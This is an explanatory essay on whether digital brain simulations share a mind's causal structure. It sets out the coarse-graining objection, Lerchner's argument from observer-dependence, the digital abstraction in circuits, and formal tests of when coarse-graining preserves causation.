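# Do digital simulations of a mind share its causal structure? The coarse-graining objection and the functionalist replies

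## What does it mean for a simulation to share the causal structure of a mind?

A brain simulation is a computer program whose stored numbers stand for features of a brain, such as the voltage across each cell's membrane or the strength of each connection between cells. The program updates those numbers step by step to match how the brain would change. Philosophers and neuroscientists disagree about whether a sufficiently complete simulation would have a mind or would only depict one.

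Part of the disagreement is about how much detail a simulation must preserve. Every program leaves out most of the physics of the machine that runs it, and every brain model leaves out most of the biology of the brain. According to the coarse-graining objection, the omitted detail includes the real causal dynamics, so a simulated agent cannot have the causal structure of a living one. Computational functionalists reply that a mind depends on organisation at some coarser level, and that a digital machine can physically have that organisation.

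### The terms of the dispute

Computational functionalism is the view that performing the right computation is enough for having a mind, including conscious experience, whatever material does the computing. It is a narrower form of functionalism, the view that a state counts as a belief or a pain because of the job it does, meaning what causes it and what it causes. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, use the heart as an analogy. Anything that pumps blood in the right way is a heart, whether it is made of muscle, plastic or titanium. Computational functionalists add that the jobs that matter for minds are information processing. For example, a laptop and a clerk with index cards can follow the same procedure for sorting names, and both really sort them.

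Substrate independence is the claim that organisation alone determines whether a system has a mind, so the system's material (its "substrate") matters only because it carries that organisation. Money seems to work like this, since a bank balance buys as much as the same sum in notes. Chandaria and colleagues warn against inferring substrate independence from the weaker fact that more than one material can fill a role. A knife can be made of steel or ceramic, but not of every material. Seth (2025), in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, defends the main rival view, biological naturalism, which holds that consciousness depends on properties of living systems and not on computation alone.

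Consciousness here means phenomenal consciousness, which is subjective experience, or what it is like to be in some state. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025) give the feeling of a scraped knee and the taste of chocolate as examples.

A system's causal structure is the pattern of which states bring about which others, including what would happen if someone changed a state. For example, when a staircase lamp has a switch at each end of the stairs, flipping either switch reverses the lamp. This is true of the wiring even when nobody is using it, and an electrician could rebuild the circuit with different parts and keep the pattern. In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (2012, written in 1993), Chalmers calls such a pattern the system's "causal topology". He argues that it stays the same if the system is moved or stretched,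 or if a neuron is replaced with a chip that gives the same outputs for the same inputs.

A system's microstate is its full physical state. For the air in a room, this includes the position and velocity of every molecule. A macrostate is a group of microstates treated as one, such as all those in which a thermometer in the room would read 20 degrees. Coarse-graining is the many-to-one mapping from microstates to macrostates, which discards the differences within each group. A clock that shows only hours and minutes coarse-grains time in the same way, since it displays 10:42 for sixty different seconds. Grain is the level of detail, in space, time and magnitude, at which someone describes a system. A wall calendar has a coarser grain than the clock because it distinguishes only days.

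Whether a coarse grain loses anything important depends on the purpose. For example, measuring time to the minute is precise enough for catching a train but not for timing a sprint. Chandaria and colleagues reframe the dispute about minds as a search for the coarsest grain that still keeps every difference relevant to consciousness. Computational functionalists expect to find this grain at the level of algorithms, while biological naturalists expect it to lie lower, in the biology.

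### Four relations that "simulation" runs together

Kanai and Ma (2026) defend one form of functionalism in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*. They distinguish four relations that a physical system can have to the thing it resembles. Four examples help to tell them apart: a weather model of a storm, a recording of a brain, a running brain model, and a physical copy of a brain.

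External simulation is the weakest relation. A machine externally simulates a storm when an observer interprets the machine's states as representing the storm's states. For example, numbers in a weather model count as pressures and wind speeds because meteorologists read them that way. A recording satisfies this relation as well as a working model does.

A machine implements a computation when its physical states correspond to the computation's states and the correspondence holds at every step, for all relevant inputs. Chalmers spells this out for simple automata. Let f map physical states to computational states, and suppose the computation has a rule that state S with input I leads to state S′. Then whenever the machine is in a physical state s with f(s) = S and receives an input corresponding to I, it must reliably move to some physical state s′ with f(s′) = S′.

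A turnstile implements a computation with two states. A coin changes it from locked to open, a push changes it back, and a push while it is locked has no effect. The last rule must hold even on a day when everybody pays and nobody pushes the turnstile while it is locked.

A recording of a brain's activity does not share the brain's causal structure. Suppose a laboratory recorded the activity of every neuron in a brain for ten minutes and played the file back. The playback would match the brain's activity at every moment. But it would read each frame from the file instead of computing it from the previous frame, so if someone altered a neuron's value in minute three, minute four would play exactly as before. In the brain, the same alteration could have changed everything that followed. A stored wiring diagram of the brain is even further from sharing that structure, because nothing happens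 in it.

Kanai and Ma think implementation leaves open where the groups of physical states come from. An observer might devise a code under which the states of some complicated object track a computation, even across many inputs, although the groups exist only in the code. Intrinsic realisation rules this out because it requires, in addition to implementation, that each group reflect a real difference in the system, one that affects how the system behaves and responds to disturbance. The turnstile meets this requirement because "locked" and "open" differ in whether the bar will move.

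The running brain model is a harder case. One question is whether changing a single model neuron's stored voltage from outside affects the rest of the model as the same change would affect the brain. Kanai and Ma say that whether an ordinary digital computer qualifies depends on how its hardware and program are organised, and cannot be settled by calling what it runs a "simulation".

Duplication is the strongest relation. A duplicate reproduces both the relevant organisation and the relevant physical constitution of the original. Of the four objects, only the physical copy of a brain is a duplicate.

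| | Represents the target to an observer | Implements the target's organisation | Realises it intrinsically | Has the same physical constitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather model of a storm | Yes | In part, at the model's grain | Open | No |
| Recording of a brain | Yes | No | No | No |
| Running brain model | Yes | If the model is accurate | Open | No |
| Physical copy of a brain | Only if someone uses it as a model | Yes | Yes | Yes |

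The left-hand column is independent of the others. Whether an object represents a brain depends on its users, and we can't infer from it what the object does by itself. So one machine can both simulate a brain and realise the brain's organisation.

### Simulated water is not wet

The best-known argument against simulated minds is that simulated water does not wet the computer, so there is no reason to expect a simulated brain to be conscious. Chalmers, who answers a version about hurricanes, attributes the argument to the philosopher John Searle, among others. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) still uses this kind of analogy, comparing the claim that a perfect simulation of a mind becomes a mind to the claim that a simulated kidney filters blood.

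The slogan is true, but it is about duplication. Even if a weather model earned an unqualified "yes" in every column of the table except the last, the computer running it would still be dry, because wetting something takes water. The computer's dryness is evidence that some properties do not come with causal structure, however much of it a machine has. It is not evidence that the model lacks the storm's causal structure.

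Chalmers calls a property an organisational invariant if it survives any change that preserves causal topology. Flying is not one, since a plane moved to the ground keeps its causal topology but no longer flies. Digestion is not one either, since a stomach whose parts were replaced with pieces of metal that interact in the same pattern would eventually stop breaking down food. The wetness analogy works against simulated minds only if having a mind is not an organisational invariant, and the two sides disagree about whether it is.

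Other analogies support the opposite view. Chandaria and colleagues point out that a program that simulates a desk calculator really does add, since given 2 + 2, it returns 4. They conclude that the wetness argument assumes a view about the level at which consciousness occurs without supporting it. Seth is a co-author, and the paper cites him for a similar argument, so people who aren't functionalists can also find the wetness argument inconclusive.

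The calculator example is also inconclusive, because it shows that simulating some things produces real instances of them but leaves open whether minds are among those things. Chalmers adds that wind and air are part of the notion of a hurricane, whereas no particular material is so obviously part of the notion of thinking. That seems right, but a biological naturalist can answer that people discover many physical requirements by investigation, and that the ordinary concept of a thing may give no hint of them. Functionalists need a positive argument that minds are organisational invariants, and Chalmers offers one based on gradually replacing neurons with chips.

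Kanai and Ma add that, inside a detailed enough simulated world, simulated water might make a simulated body float, dissolve simulated salt and register as cold on simulated skin. These effects would occur within the simulation, while the computer running it stayed dry. Whether they amount to wetness depends on which domain of causes and effects one has in mind.

### Two different coarse-grainings

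If the issue is causal structure rather than material, the serious worry is that a simulation leaves out detail. This happens in two places, and much of the confusion in this debate comes from treating them as one.

One coarse-graining maps the living brain to the model. A modeller chooses variables, perhaps the firing times of neurons and the strengths of their connections, and leaves out the rest, so many different brain states count as the same model state.

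The other leads from the chip to the bits. Voltages in a circuit vary continuously, but the circuit is designed to sort them into 0s and 1s. On one chip, for example, a voltage below 0.3 volts might count as a 0 and one above 0.7 volts as a 1. Groups of bits represent numbers, which serve as the model's variables.

The two mappings start from different physical objects and both end at the model. Let x be a physical state of the brain and y a physical state of the chip. Let a(x) be the model state to which the modeller assigns x, and b(y) the model state that the chip's bits encode. The chip shares the brain's causal structure at the model's grain if, whenever a(x) = b(y) and the brain and chip receive corresponding inputs or disturbances, their states one model step later, x′ and y′, satisfy a(x′) = b(y′). If chance is involved, the probabilities of the next model states must match instead.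 The brain and chip need not have anything in common below that grain. Kanai and Ma's formal theory has the same form but sets stricter conditions on both mappings.

The two coarse-grainings can go wrong independently and in different ways. Suppose a model tracks only the firing of neurons, but chemical signals from the brain's supporting cells also affect which neurons fire next. Then the model is wrong about the brain. The machine running it has nothing that corresponds to those signals, and a better chip would not add it. Whether brains work this way is a question for neuroscience.

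When an engineer reads voltages as bits, every fluctuation is still physically present in the chip, and the voltages still drive the program from one step to the next. The program has no terms for the fluctuations. The worry is whether the grouping into 0s and 1s belongs to the chip itself. *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026) argues that it does not, because sorting continuous physics into a finite set of meaningful states requires an agent who already has experiences.

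The two mappings are easy to confuse because neurons and transistors both have continuous voltages that are converted to discrete values. When a program stores a neuron's membrane voltage to a fixed number of decimal places, the rounding is part of the mapping from the brain. Sorting the transistors' own voltages into discrete states is part of the mapping from the chip. Someone who objects that digital simulation leaves out "the continuous dynamics" should specify whether they mean the brain's or the chip's.

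### Working as a mind works, and having experiences

A further question is which mental properties a machine would have if it shared a mind's causal structure. Chalmers divides mental properties into psychological properties, such as learning, perceiving and believing, which are defined by their causal role, and phenomenal properties, which concern how things feel.

For psychological properties the step from structure to mind is short. To remember where the keys are is, roughly, to be in a state that past events brought about and that now guides the search. If a running brain model had the brain's causal structure at the grain that governs behaviour, it would have states with those roles, and there would be little left to argue about. (Knowledge and some beliefs also depend on the surroundings, as Chalmers notes, so the model would need a suitable environment as well.)

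Chalmers acknowledges that phenomenal properties are a harder case. The definition of a scraped knee's sting doesn't imply that anything with the right causal roles feels it. That conclusion requires a further premise, that experience accompanies the right causal organisation, which computational functionalists accept and biological naturalists reject.

The coarse-graining objection is thus broader than the slogan about water. Someone who uses the slogan can grant that a simulated brain thinks and remembers, and deny only that it feels anything. But if a simulated agent lacked the causal structure of a living one at every grain that matters, its thinking and remembering would be in doubt as well as its experience.

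Accepting or rejecting computational functionalism does not settle whether a digital machine could be conscious. Campero and colleagues point out that a person can accept computational functionalism and still deny that any digital computer could be conscious, because they think the computation has to be analog. A person can also reject computational functionalism and allow that a digital machine might be conscious, provided its hardware has the right physical features.

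## What is lost when voltages are read as bits?

Engineers build digital circuits so that small differences in voltage don't affect the result. The coarse-graining objection starts from this fact. If a program's 0s and 1s leave out most of what the electricity in a chip does, it can seem that they don't cause the chip's behavior, and that a mind made of 0s and 1s wouldn't cause anything either. To judge the objection, we need to know which differences a computer discards, and at what point.

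### From voltage to number

A voltage can stand directly for a quantity. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The Digital Abstraction* (2017) gives the example of a picture in which 0 volts means black, 1 volt means white and voltages in between mean shades of grey. Every circuit that handles the picture adds a small error. The next circuit can't remove it, because a slightly wrong voltage is also the right voltage for a slightly different grey, so the errors add up and the picture blurs.

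Digital circuits avoid this by using only two values with a gap between them. *Power supply voltage and interface standard for non-terminated digital integrated circuits*, from Japan's electronics industry association, JEITA, gives figures for signals between chips. With a 1-volt supply, a chip sending a 1 must output at least 0.75 V, and the receiving chip must accept anything from 0.65 V upwards as a 1. For a 0, the sender must output at most 0.25 V, and the receiver must accept anything up to 0.35 V. The 0.1 V difference between the sender's and receiver's limits, called the noise margin, is how much electrical noise a signal can pick up on the way and still count as the same bit. The standard doesn't guarantee how a receiver will read a voltage between 0.35 V and 0.65 V.

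Now suppose that one wire carries 0.82 V and another 0.97 V. Both voltages count as 1. Each wire leads to an inverter, a small transistor circuit whose output is low when its input is high, and vice versa. Under the JEITA limits, an inverter's output has to fall by at least 0.5 V as its input rises from 0.35 V to 0.65 V. The circuit must therefore amplify changes in the middle of the range. But its output can't go beyond the supply voltage, so it must respond only weakly near the ends of the range. For illustration, the inverter with the 0.82 V input might output 0.03 V and the other 0.01 V. The difference has then shrunk from 0.15 V to 0.02 V, and a second pair of inverters would shrink it further.

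The difference between 0.82 V and 0.97 V still has physical effects. At the lower voltage, the transistors switch less completely, so the inverter takes slightly longer to change its output and leaks slightly more current, which warms the chip.

The computer's clock, a signal that rises and falls at a regular rate, then removes the difference in timing. As MIT OpenCourseWare's *Sequential Logic* (2017) explains, a register, a circuit that stores bits, samples its input when the clock rises and holds that value until the next rise. If the clock rises every 1,000 picoseconds, it doesn't matter whether a 1 reaches the register 300 or 320 picoseconds after the last rise. *Sequential Logic* describes exactly when signals change as largely unimportant, as long as they hold steady briefly before and after the clock rises.

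Inside the register, two inverters feed each other in a loop with two stable states. If noise shifts the voltages slightly, the loop pulls them back. Between the stable states is a balance point, like a pencil standing on its tip, where a microscopic difference would determine which way the loop tips and therefore the value of the bit. Engineers set timing rules to keep circuits away from this point.

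Finally, the program treats groups of bits as numbers. Suppose it stores a model neuron's membrane voltage as −65 millivolts in the common 32-bit floating-point format. One bit gives the sign, eight give a power of two and 23 give a fraction, so the stored pattern is 1 10000101 00000100000000000000000. The nearest other values the format can express are about 0.0000076 millivolts away. Flipping any of the 32 bits would change the number, but raising the voltage of a 1 from 0.82 V to 0.97 V would not.

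| Step | Two cases that differ physically | What both cases have in common |
|---|---|---|
| Voltage to bit | The wire is at 0.82 V or 0.97 V | The bit is 1 |
| Bit to register | The 1 arrives after 300 or 320 picoseconds | The register stores 1 when the clock next rises |
| Register to number | The 32 storage loops hold slightly different voltages | The number is −65 |
| Number to program variable | The number sits in one part of the memory or another | The model neuron is at −65 millivolts |

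The program would also store a real neuron's −65.000003 millivolts as −65, but that loss belongs to the mapping from the brain.

### Lerchner's argument

In *The Abstraction Fallacy*, Alexander Lerchner of Google DeepMind bases the objection on facts like these. He starts with the standard account of implementation, in which a mapping f matches physical states to computational ones, and draws it as a square. Physics takes the machine from p to p′ along the bottom, the algorithm leads from A to A′ along the top, and f maps p to A and p′ to A′. For the inverter, p is an input of 0.82 V, which f maps to 1. Physics produces an output of 0.03 V, which f maps to 0, the same result the algorithm gives for an input of 1.

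Lerchner argues that A is a concept, such as red, which an agent acquires by having many experiences of red and extracting what they share. He argues that the mapping f is an association in the mind of a "mapmaker", someone who has decided that certain voltages will stand for certain concepts. If he is right, an experiencing agent has to exist before any computation does. Functionalists think physics gives rise to computation and computation to consciousness, whereas he thinks physics gives rise to consciousness, consciousness to concepts, and concepts to computation.

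Lerchner then imagines a voltage that rises from 2.0 V to 2.1 V. The rise is a real electrical event with physical effects, but it doesn't change the computation, because both voltages count as the same symbol. He concludes that the dynamics of the computation depend entirely on the mapmaker's rules and do not "supervene" on the physics of the chip. One set of facts supervenes on another if the first can't differ unless the second differs too.

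This conclusion doesn't follow. The example of 2.0 V and 2.1 V shows that the physics can differ while the computation stays the same, which supervenience allows. Supervenience rules out a difference in the computation without a difference in the physics. Exam grades, for example, supervene on marks even though 71 and 74 both earn a B, because two students with the same marks can't get different grades. Once someone has fixed the mapping, the voltages settle the bits, so the same voltages can't give different computations. That is possible only if the mapping isn't fixed, and Lerchner gives a different example of that case, in which one series of voltages could stand for either a melody or a list of share prices.

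Functionalists might reply that circuits sort their own voltages into two kinds without anyone's help. Lerchner answers by distinguishing discretisation from alphabetization. Discretisation happens when a physical system settles into one of a few stable states, such as a transistor holding at 5 V, and he accepts that this is a property of the hardware. Alphabetization means assigning those states to a finite set of symbols, such as 0 and 1, which he thinks only a mapmaker can do.

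A loop of inverters settles into one of two states and returns to it after a small disturbance, and what the rest of the circuit does next depends on which state the loop is in. All of this would be true even if nobody had named the states 0 and 1. It may take a mind to put 0.82 V and 0.97 V under one name, but the two voltages have nearly the same effect on the next inverter whether or not anyone does so.

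Abbott (2019), in *The Bit (and Three Other Abstractions) Define the Borderline*, agrees with Lerchner that abstractions exist only in minds. He writes that we build light switches so that flipping one changes the world in a way we understand as the light being on or off. But he also discusses a bee that flies to a flower. The bee can't be responding to one precise pattern of shapes and colours, since a slightly different pattern would usually attract it just as well. Abbott is unwilling to say that every organism that generalises this way has concepts, and he calls such cases "proto-abstractions". A functionalist can say that a computer only needs many different physical states to have the same effect, whether or not anything has a concept of what they share.

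Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, defend Lerchner's conclusion and trace it back through several decades of earlier work. They borrow a distinction between signals and symbols from the philosopher Ernst Cassirer. A signal, such as 5 V in a circuit, is a physical state that causes a definite response in a suitable system. Signals can combine through logical operations such as AND and NOT and remain entirely physical. A symbol has a meaning, which Bishop and Nasuto think no amount of physical organisation can produce. If we accept this distinction, we have good reason to doubt that computers understand anything, but not that they have the causal organisation of a logical circuit, which consists of signals combining through these operations.

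Connecting the computer to a robot body would not satisfy Lerchner either. A sensor turns heat into a continuous voltage, a converter turns the voltage into a whole number, the program manipulates the number, and a motor turns the result back into force. He argues that the conversion has already removed the continuous physics, so the program works only on symbols. Bishop and Nasuto point out that John Searle gave much the same answer to people who proposed putting his Chinese Room, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following rules for manipulating the characters, inside a robot. But they also describe the whole route from the world through the sensor to the motor as physical. The computer holds the whole number as a row of voltages, which are as continuous as the sensor's voltage.

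Lerchner's best illustration of lost detail is the mechanical heart, an analogy that functionalists use to support their own view. Besides pumping blood, a living heart releases hormones, helps to regulate metabolism and exchanges signals with the nervous system. He says that patients with mechanical hearts often have subtle health problems throughout the body because the engineers copied only the pumping. He thinks the mismatch is even worse for neurons, which functionalists treat as senders and receivers of electrical signals although they are living cells in a chemical and hormonal network.

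This is a good warning about models, but the patients' trouble arises because the device's designer copied too few functions. A better device could release the missing hormone. The corresponding mistake in a brain simulation would be to leave hormones out of the model, not to count 2.0 V and 2.1 V as the same bit.

### Two arguments in one

The objection combines an argument about missing causes with an argument about interpretation. The argument from loss goes as follows.

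1. A chip moves from one state to the next because of its exact physical state, including its exact voltages.
2. A program's states group together physical states with different exact voltages.
3. So a description in terms of the program's states omits some of the real causes of what the chip does.
4. The causal structure of a living mind includes all of its real causes, in full detail.
5. So running a program can't give a chip the causal structure of a living mind.

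The argument from observer-dependence has different premises.

1. Voltages count as 0s and 1s only relative to someone who interprets them.
2. A computation exists only where something counts as its symbols.
3. A mind does not exist only relative to an interpreter. A toothache hurts whether or not anyone else interprets the sufferer's brain.
4. So having a mind can't consist in performing a computation.

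A person can accept the argument from loss and reject the argument from observer-dependence, or the reverse. Analog machines show the difference because they use continuous quantities directly, without sorting them into 0s and 1s, and so might escape an objection based only on loss. Lerchner thinks his objection still applies to them. He says an analog clock is metal in motion until someone maps the angles of its hands to times of day, and he says the same of brain-like analog chips. His case therefore rests mainly on observer-dependence.

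The weakest premise in the argument from loss is that sharing a causal structure requires matching every physical detail. Nobody's brain is in exactly the same physical state on two different days, and its temperature and chemistry slightly affect how it responds. By that standard, a person's brain on Tuesday would not share the causal structure it had on Monday. The objector therefore has to say that only some details matter, and then show that a simulation omits some of those.

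When a working chip's voltages are read as bits, the difference between 0.82 V and 0.97 V is lost. That difference affects heat and causes tiny delays, but the designers have made sure it doesn't affect which bit comes next. The grouping of voltages into bits is therefore closed, meaning that differences within a group never affect which group follows. A closed grouping leaves out nothing that its own next step depends on. The coarse-graining objection has more force when applied to the brain, because no engineer designed neurons to keep chemical differences from affecting what they do next.

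The argument from observer-dependence rests entirely on its first premise. Lerchner's concession about discretisation weakens that premise, but Bishop and Nasuto argue that physical facts alone don't settle which states to distinguish, where a system's boundary lies or how to interpret what happens inside it. They say that even philosophers who define computation by physical mechanism have to make these choices. The two stable states of one storage loop seem to leave little to choose, but a whole processor leaves many more options.

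### Does a bit cause anything?

Lerchner also argues that computational states have no causal effects at all. He distinguishes vehicle causality, which comes from a machine's physical states, from content causality, which would come from what those states mean. He says a logic gate switches because the voltage crosses a threshold, not because it hurts, and would switch in the same way if the symbol referred to nothing.

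He connects this to the principle, which he takes from the philosopher Jaegwon Kim, that any physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. This is called causal closure, and is unrelated to the closure of a coarse-graining. Saying "I am in pain" moves air, which is a physical event. If the pain helped to cause the words, it must itself have physical power.

Kim used the same principle in his exclusion argument. Suppose an inverter's input is 0.97 V and its output drops to nearly zero. The exact input voltage, together with the state of the circuit, is enough to cause the drop. If the input's being a 1 is a separate fact that is also enough to cause the drop, then the drop has two sufficient causes, like the death of someone hit by two fatal bullets at the same moment. This might happen occasionally, but it is hard to believe it happens every time a gate switches. So either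 the input's being a 1 is nothing over and above the physical state, or it causes nothing.

The best-known reply uses the interventionist account of causation, which James Woodward did most to develop. On this account, X causes Y if changing X from outside in some way, without affecting Y by another route, would change Y or its probability. To find the cause of the inverter's low output, we ask what the output would have been with other inputs. Lowering the input from 0.97 V to 0.82 V would still have given a 0, but lowering it to 0.10 V would have given a 1. The output bit depends on whether the input is high or low, so citing the exact figure of 0.97 V adds irrelevant detail.

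Lerchner's own explanation of the gate is coarse-grained. He says that it switches because the voltage crosses a threshold, which a great many exact voltages would do.

Kim's defenders can object that the test is unfair because nobody can change the bit while holding the voltage constant, so no experiment isolates what the bit contributes by itself. Interventionists answer that an experimenter has to hold only competing causes constant, and the voltage doesn't compete with the bit because it makes up the bit. Likewise, nobody can change the temperature of a gas while keeping every molecule's motion the same, yet few people conclude that heating a sealed container cannot make it burst.

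A deeper objection is that causing something means producing it, by pushing or transferring energy, and not just making a difference to it. On that view, a bit has no causal power of its own because it adds no push to the one its voltage gives. But a neuron's firing likewise adds no push to the one its ions give, so the same argument would also deny causal power to neurons and almost everything else that biologists study.

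The reply shows that being high or low can be a cause, but not that meaning can be. Lerchner is right that a gate would switch the same way whatever its input stood for, but functionalists don't usually claim otherwise. Since they define pain by its causal role, they don't need a separate force that comes from its meaning. The same point applies to brains, since a neuron fires when its membrane voltage crosses a threshold, whatever the firing may be about.

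Lerchner would say that brains are different because experience consists in their physical dynamics, so the pain and the physical cause are the same thing. This escapes the exclusion argument. But functionalists can likewise say that the pain in a given machine is the physical state that occupies the right role. Causal closure is compatible with both answers, so it can't be used to choose between them.

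### Experience in the hardware

Even if the objection succeeded, it would not show that computers have no experiences. Lerchner argues that if a robot's chip did produce experience, it would do so because of its material, whichever algorithm it ran. He also accepts that an artificial system with the right physical constitution could be conscious. Yet he concludes that digital architectures can't become moral patients, meaning beings whose welfare matters for its own sake, which doesn't follow from his premises. They show at most that a program can't be what makes a digital machine conscious. Campero and colleagues grade objections by their force, and in their terms this is a degree 1 challenge, which opposes computational functionalism but leaves digital consciousness possible.

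Some physicalists hold that experience belongs to physical processes, such as patterns in the electromagnetic field, and some of them think nearly everything has a little of it. On this view, a computer may well feel something, but what it feels depends on its own currents and fields, not on the states of the agent it simulates.

Suppose a computer simulates a person eating chocolate. Engineers can let a high voltage stand for 0 instead of 1, so they could build a second computer with the opposite convention and run the same program on it. The simulated person would go through the same states in both machines. But the electrical patterns would differ, and if experience follows those patterns, the two machines could have quite different experiences, with no particular reason to expect either to include the taste of chocolate.

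The hardware view has the advantage of needing no interpreter, because the fields in a chip are there whatever anyone takes them to represent. But it makes reports of experience nearly useless. Chip designers work hard to stop the field around one wire from disturbing its neighbours, so the fine pattern of the fields has almost no influence on the output. If the simulated person says that the chocolate is delicious, we learn nothing about what the hardware feels.

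The hardware view has even stranger consequences if the simulation is very accurate. Suppose that fields in the brain affect what people say about their experiences, and that the program models those effects correctly. The simulated person would then describe the taste of chocolate in the same words as the original, for reasons that match step by step, but on the hardware view the description would be false. A functionalist will ask why we should trust the original's description if an exactly parallel process can produce a false one. A defender of the hardware view can answer that a real field helps cause the original's words, whereas only numbers representing a field help cause the simulated person's. This answer is consistent, but it assumes that the field itself is what matters, and the reports can't show this because they would be the same either way.

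Mitchell Porter, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a reason for looking to the physics that doesn't depend on reports. He thinks there must be a definite fact about what a conscious state is. Computational states are somewhat vague at the level of microphysics, and they can only be made exact by drawing an arbitrary line. Circuits do have this vagueness, because every time a wire switches from 0 to 1 it passes through the zone between 0.35 V and 0.65 V, where the JEITA standard doesn't define which bit it carries.

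Designers deal with this by making registers wait until the wires have settled, so the vague moments don't affect the sequence of stored bits. But those moments still occur, and someone who thinks experience has to be exact at every instant can't place it in the bits. Porter admits that states of mind may be vague too. People who fall asleep with the radio on can rarely say when they stopped hearing it, and it isn't obvious that there was an exact moment.

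## When does dropping detail preserve causal structure?

A premise of the argument from loss is that a description that omits physical detail also omits causes. This is only sometimes true, and mathematicians have an exact test for when it is. A three-state system is enough to show how the test works.

### The closure test

Suppose a system is always in microstate a, b or c and may change state at each tick of a clock. Each row of the table gives the probabilities of the next state.

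| Present state | Next state a | Next state b | Next state c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| b | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| c | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

Now suppose an observer can't tell a from b. She groups them into one macrostate, A, and puts c alone in another, B. The chance of moving to B is 0.2 from either a or b. So once she knows the system is in A, finding out whether it is in a or b wouldn't improve her forecast of the next macrostate. The macrostates follow a rule of their own, in which A leads to B with probability 0.2 and B leads to A with probability 0.6.

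This grouping is closed. In general, closure requires that for any two microstates x and y in the same group, every group G and every input,

P(next state is in G | x) = P(next state is in G | y).

Mathematicians call the property strong lumpability for systems like this one, whose next state depends only on the present one. In *Software in the natural world*, Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024) work through a three-state case in which the property holds exactly when p(c|a) = p(c|b).

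Closure also means that we can coarse-grain before or after the system evolves and get the same result. Suppose the probabilities of a, b and c are now 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. If we coarse-grain first, A has probability 0.7 and B has 0.3, and the macrostate rule gives B a probability of 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.26 at the next tick. If the microstates evolve first, their probabilities become 0.40, 0.34 and 0.26, and adding the first two gives 0.74 for A, with 0.26 for B. The results agree, as they would from any starting point. Mathematicians say that the two operations commute. In matrix notation, PV = VQ, where P is the table above, Q is the corresponding table for A and B, and V records which group each microstate belongs to.

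The grouping still loses information. A system in a has a 0.5 chance of being in a at the next tick, while a system in b has a 0.1 chance, and knowing that the system is in A doesn't tell you which chance applies. But the lost information would only help predict which member of A comes next, not whether the system will be in B at the next tick or any later one.

If the row for b is changed to (0.1, 0.4, 0.5), the chance of moving to B is 0.2 from a and 0.5 from b, so there is no single chance of moving from A to B. The probability of B at the next tick is 0.29 if the microstates begin with probabilities 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, but 0.44 if they begin with 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. The macrostates start with the same probabilities in both cases and end with different ones, because the grouping hides a difference between a and b that affects how the macrostates change.

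A failure of closure can look like memory. In the altered system, the chance of returning to B at the next tick is 0.35 just after the system enters A from B, and about 0.36 if it has stayed in A for one tick. An observer who sees only macrostates might conclude that a longer stay makes a move to B more likely, but the length of the stay is only evidence about whether the system is in a or b.

Rosas and colleagues point out that most ways of grouping states fail the test for closure, so nobody can assume that a convenient description passes it.

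### Changing a system from outside

The closure test describes how a system develops when left alone, but causal structure also includes what would happen if someone changed something. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, illustrate this with cholesterol. Doctors once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease, but raising it increased the disease in some experiments and reduced it in others. Total cholesterol is the sum of LDL, which raises the risk, and HDL, which lowers it. One diet can raise the total by raising LDL and another by raising HDL. Raising total cholesterol therefore has no definite effect, and neither does putting the altered three-state system in A.

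Rubenstein and colleagues define when a high-level model escapes this problem. Let τ map low-level states to high-level states, and let ω map low-level interventions to high-level ones. The high-level model is an exact transformation of the low-level one if, for every permitted intervention i, the following two procedures give the same probabilities:

- carry out i in the low-level model, then use τ to read off the high-level result;
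- carry out ω(i) directly in the high-level model.

They also require ω to preserve the order in which interventions build on each other. If someone can remove one light bulb and then a second, it must also be possible to make the second corresponding high-level change without undoing the first.

Averages sometimes meet these conditions. Suppose two pumps feed two tanks. For each unit of power, the first pump sends one litre to the first tank and two to the second, while the second pump sends two litres to the first tank and one to the second. Each pump delivers three litres per unit, so the total power determines the total amount of water, however the operator divides the power between the pumps. If the second pump delivered four litres per unit, the total amount of water would also depend on how the power was divided. Rubenstein and colleagues prove a general version of this result for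 linear systems.

Whether a transformation is exact depends on which interventions the modeller permits. In *Abstracting Causal Models*, Beckers and Halpern (2018) show that this gives the modeller too much freedom. They compare a model in which X₂ copies X₁ with one in which the two variables are unconnected. If the only permitted intervention in the second model sets both variables to the same value at once, each model counts as an exact transformation of the other, although only the first has a causal link. The second model is like the brain recording described earlier, where each frame comes from the file and not from the previous frame.

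Beckers and Halpern let the mapping of states determine the mapping of interventions, so that a modeller can't choose the two separately to get a match. They also require every high-level state to have a low-level counterpart. In a strong abstraction, the match must extend to every possible high-level intervention. A constructive abstraction is a strong abstraction in which each high-level variable has its own separate set of low-level variables.

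One of their examples has 99 voters in three groups of 33, with two advertisements that affect all members of a group alike. A political scientist can replace the individual votes with three group totals and still correctly predict each advertisement's effect. Fixing the votes of all 33 members of a group has a counterpart in the high-level model, because it fixes the group's total, but fixing only one person's vote does not.

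*Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) treats constructive abstraction as perhaps the standard case. Beckers and Halpern conjectured that, apart from some technical exceptions, all strong abstractions are constructive, but *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) describes strong abstractions that are not. If that paper is right, a high-level description can be causally sound even when its variables don't correspond to separate parts of the machine.

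### Levels that run like software

Rosas and colleagues, including Seth, use the same ideas to ask when a natural system has something like software. Their model case is a computer executing the command c = a + b. The value of c depends on the values of a and b, not on details such as the spin of the electrons in the transistors.

Rosas and colleagues look for such levels by sorting a system's detailed histories by what each implies about its future macrostates, then sorting its macrostate histories the same way. If the two sortings match, every microscopic difference that matters to future macrostates already shows up at the macro level. They call this causal closure, which is unrelated to Kim's principle of the same name. They prove that a level is causally closed exactly when the microscopic history adds no information about future macrostates beyond what the macrostate history provides.

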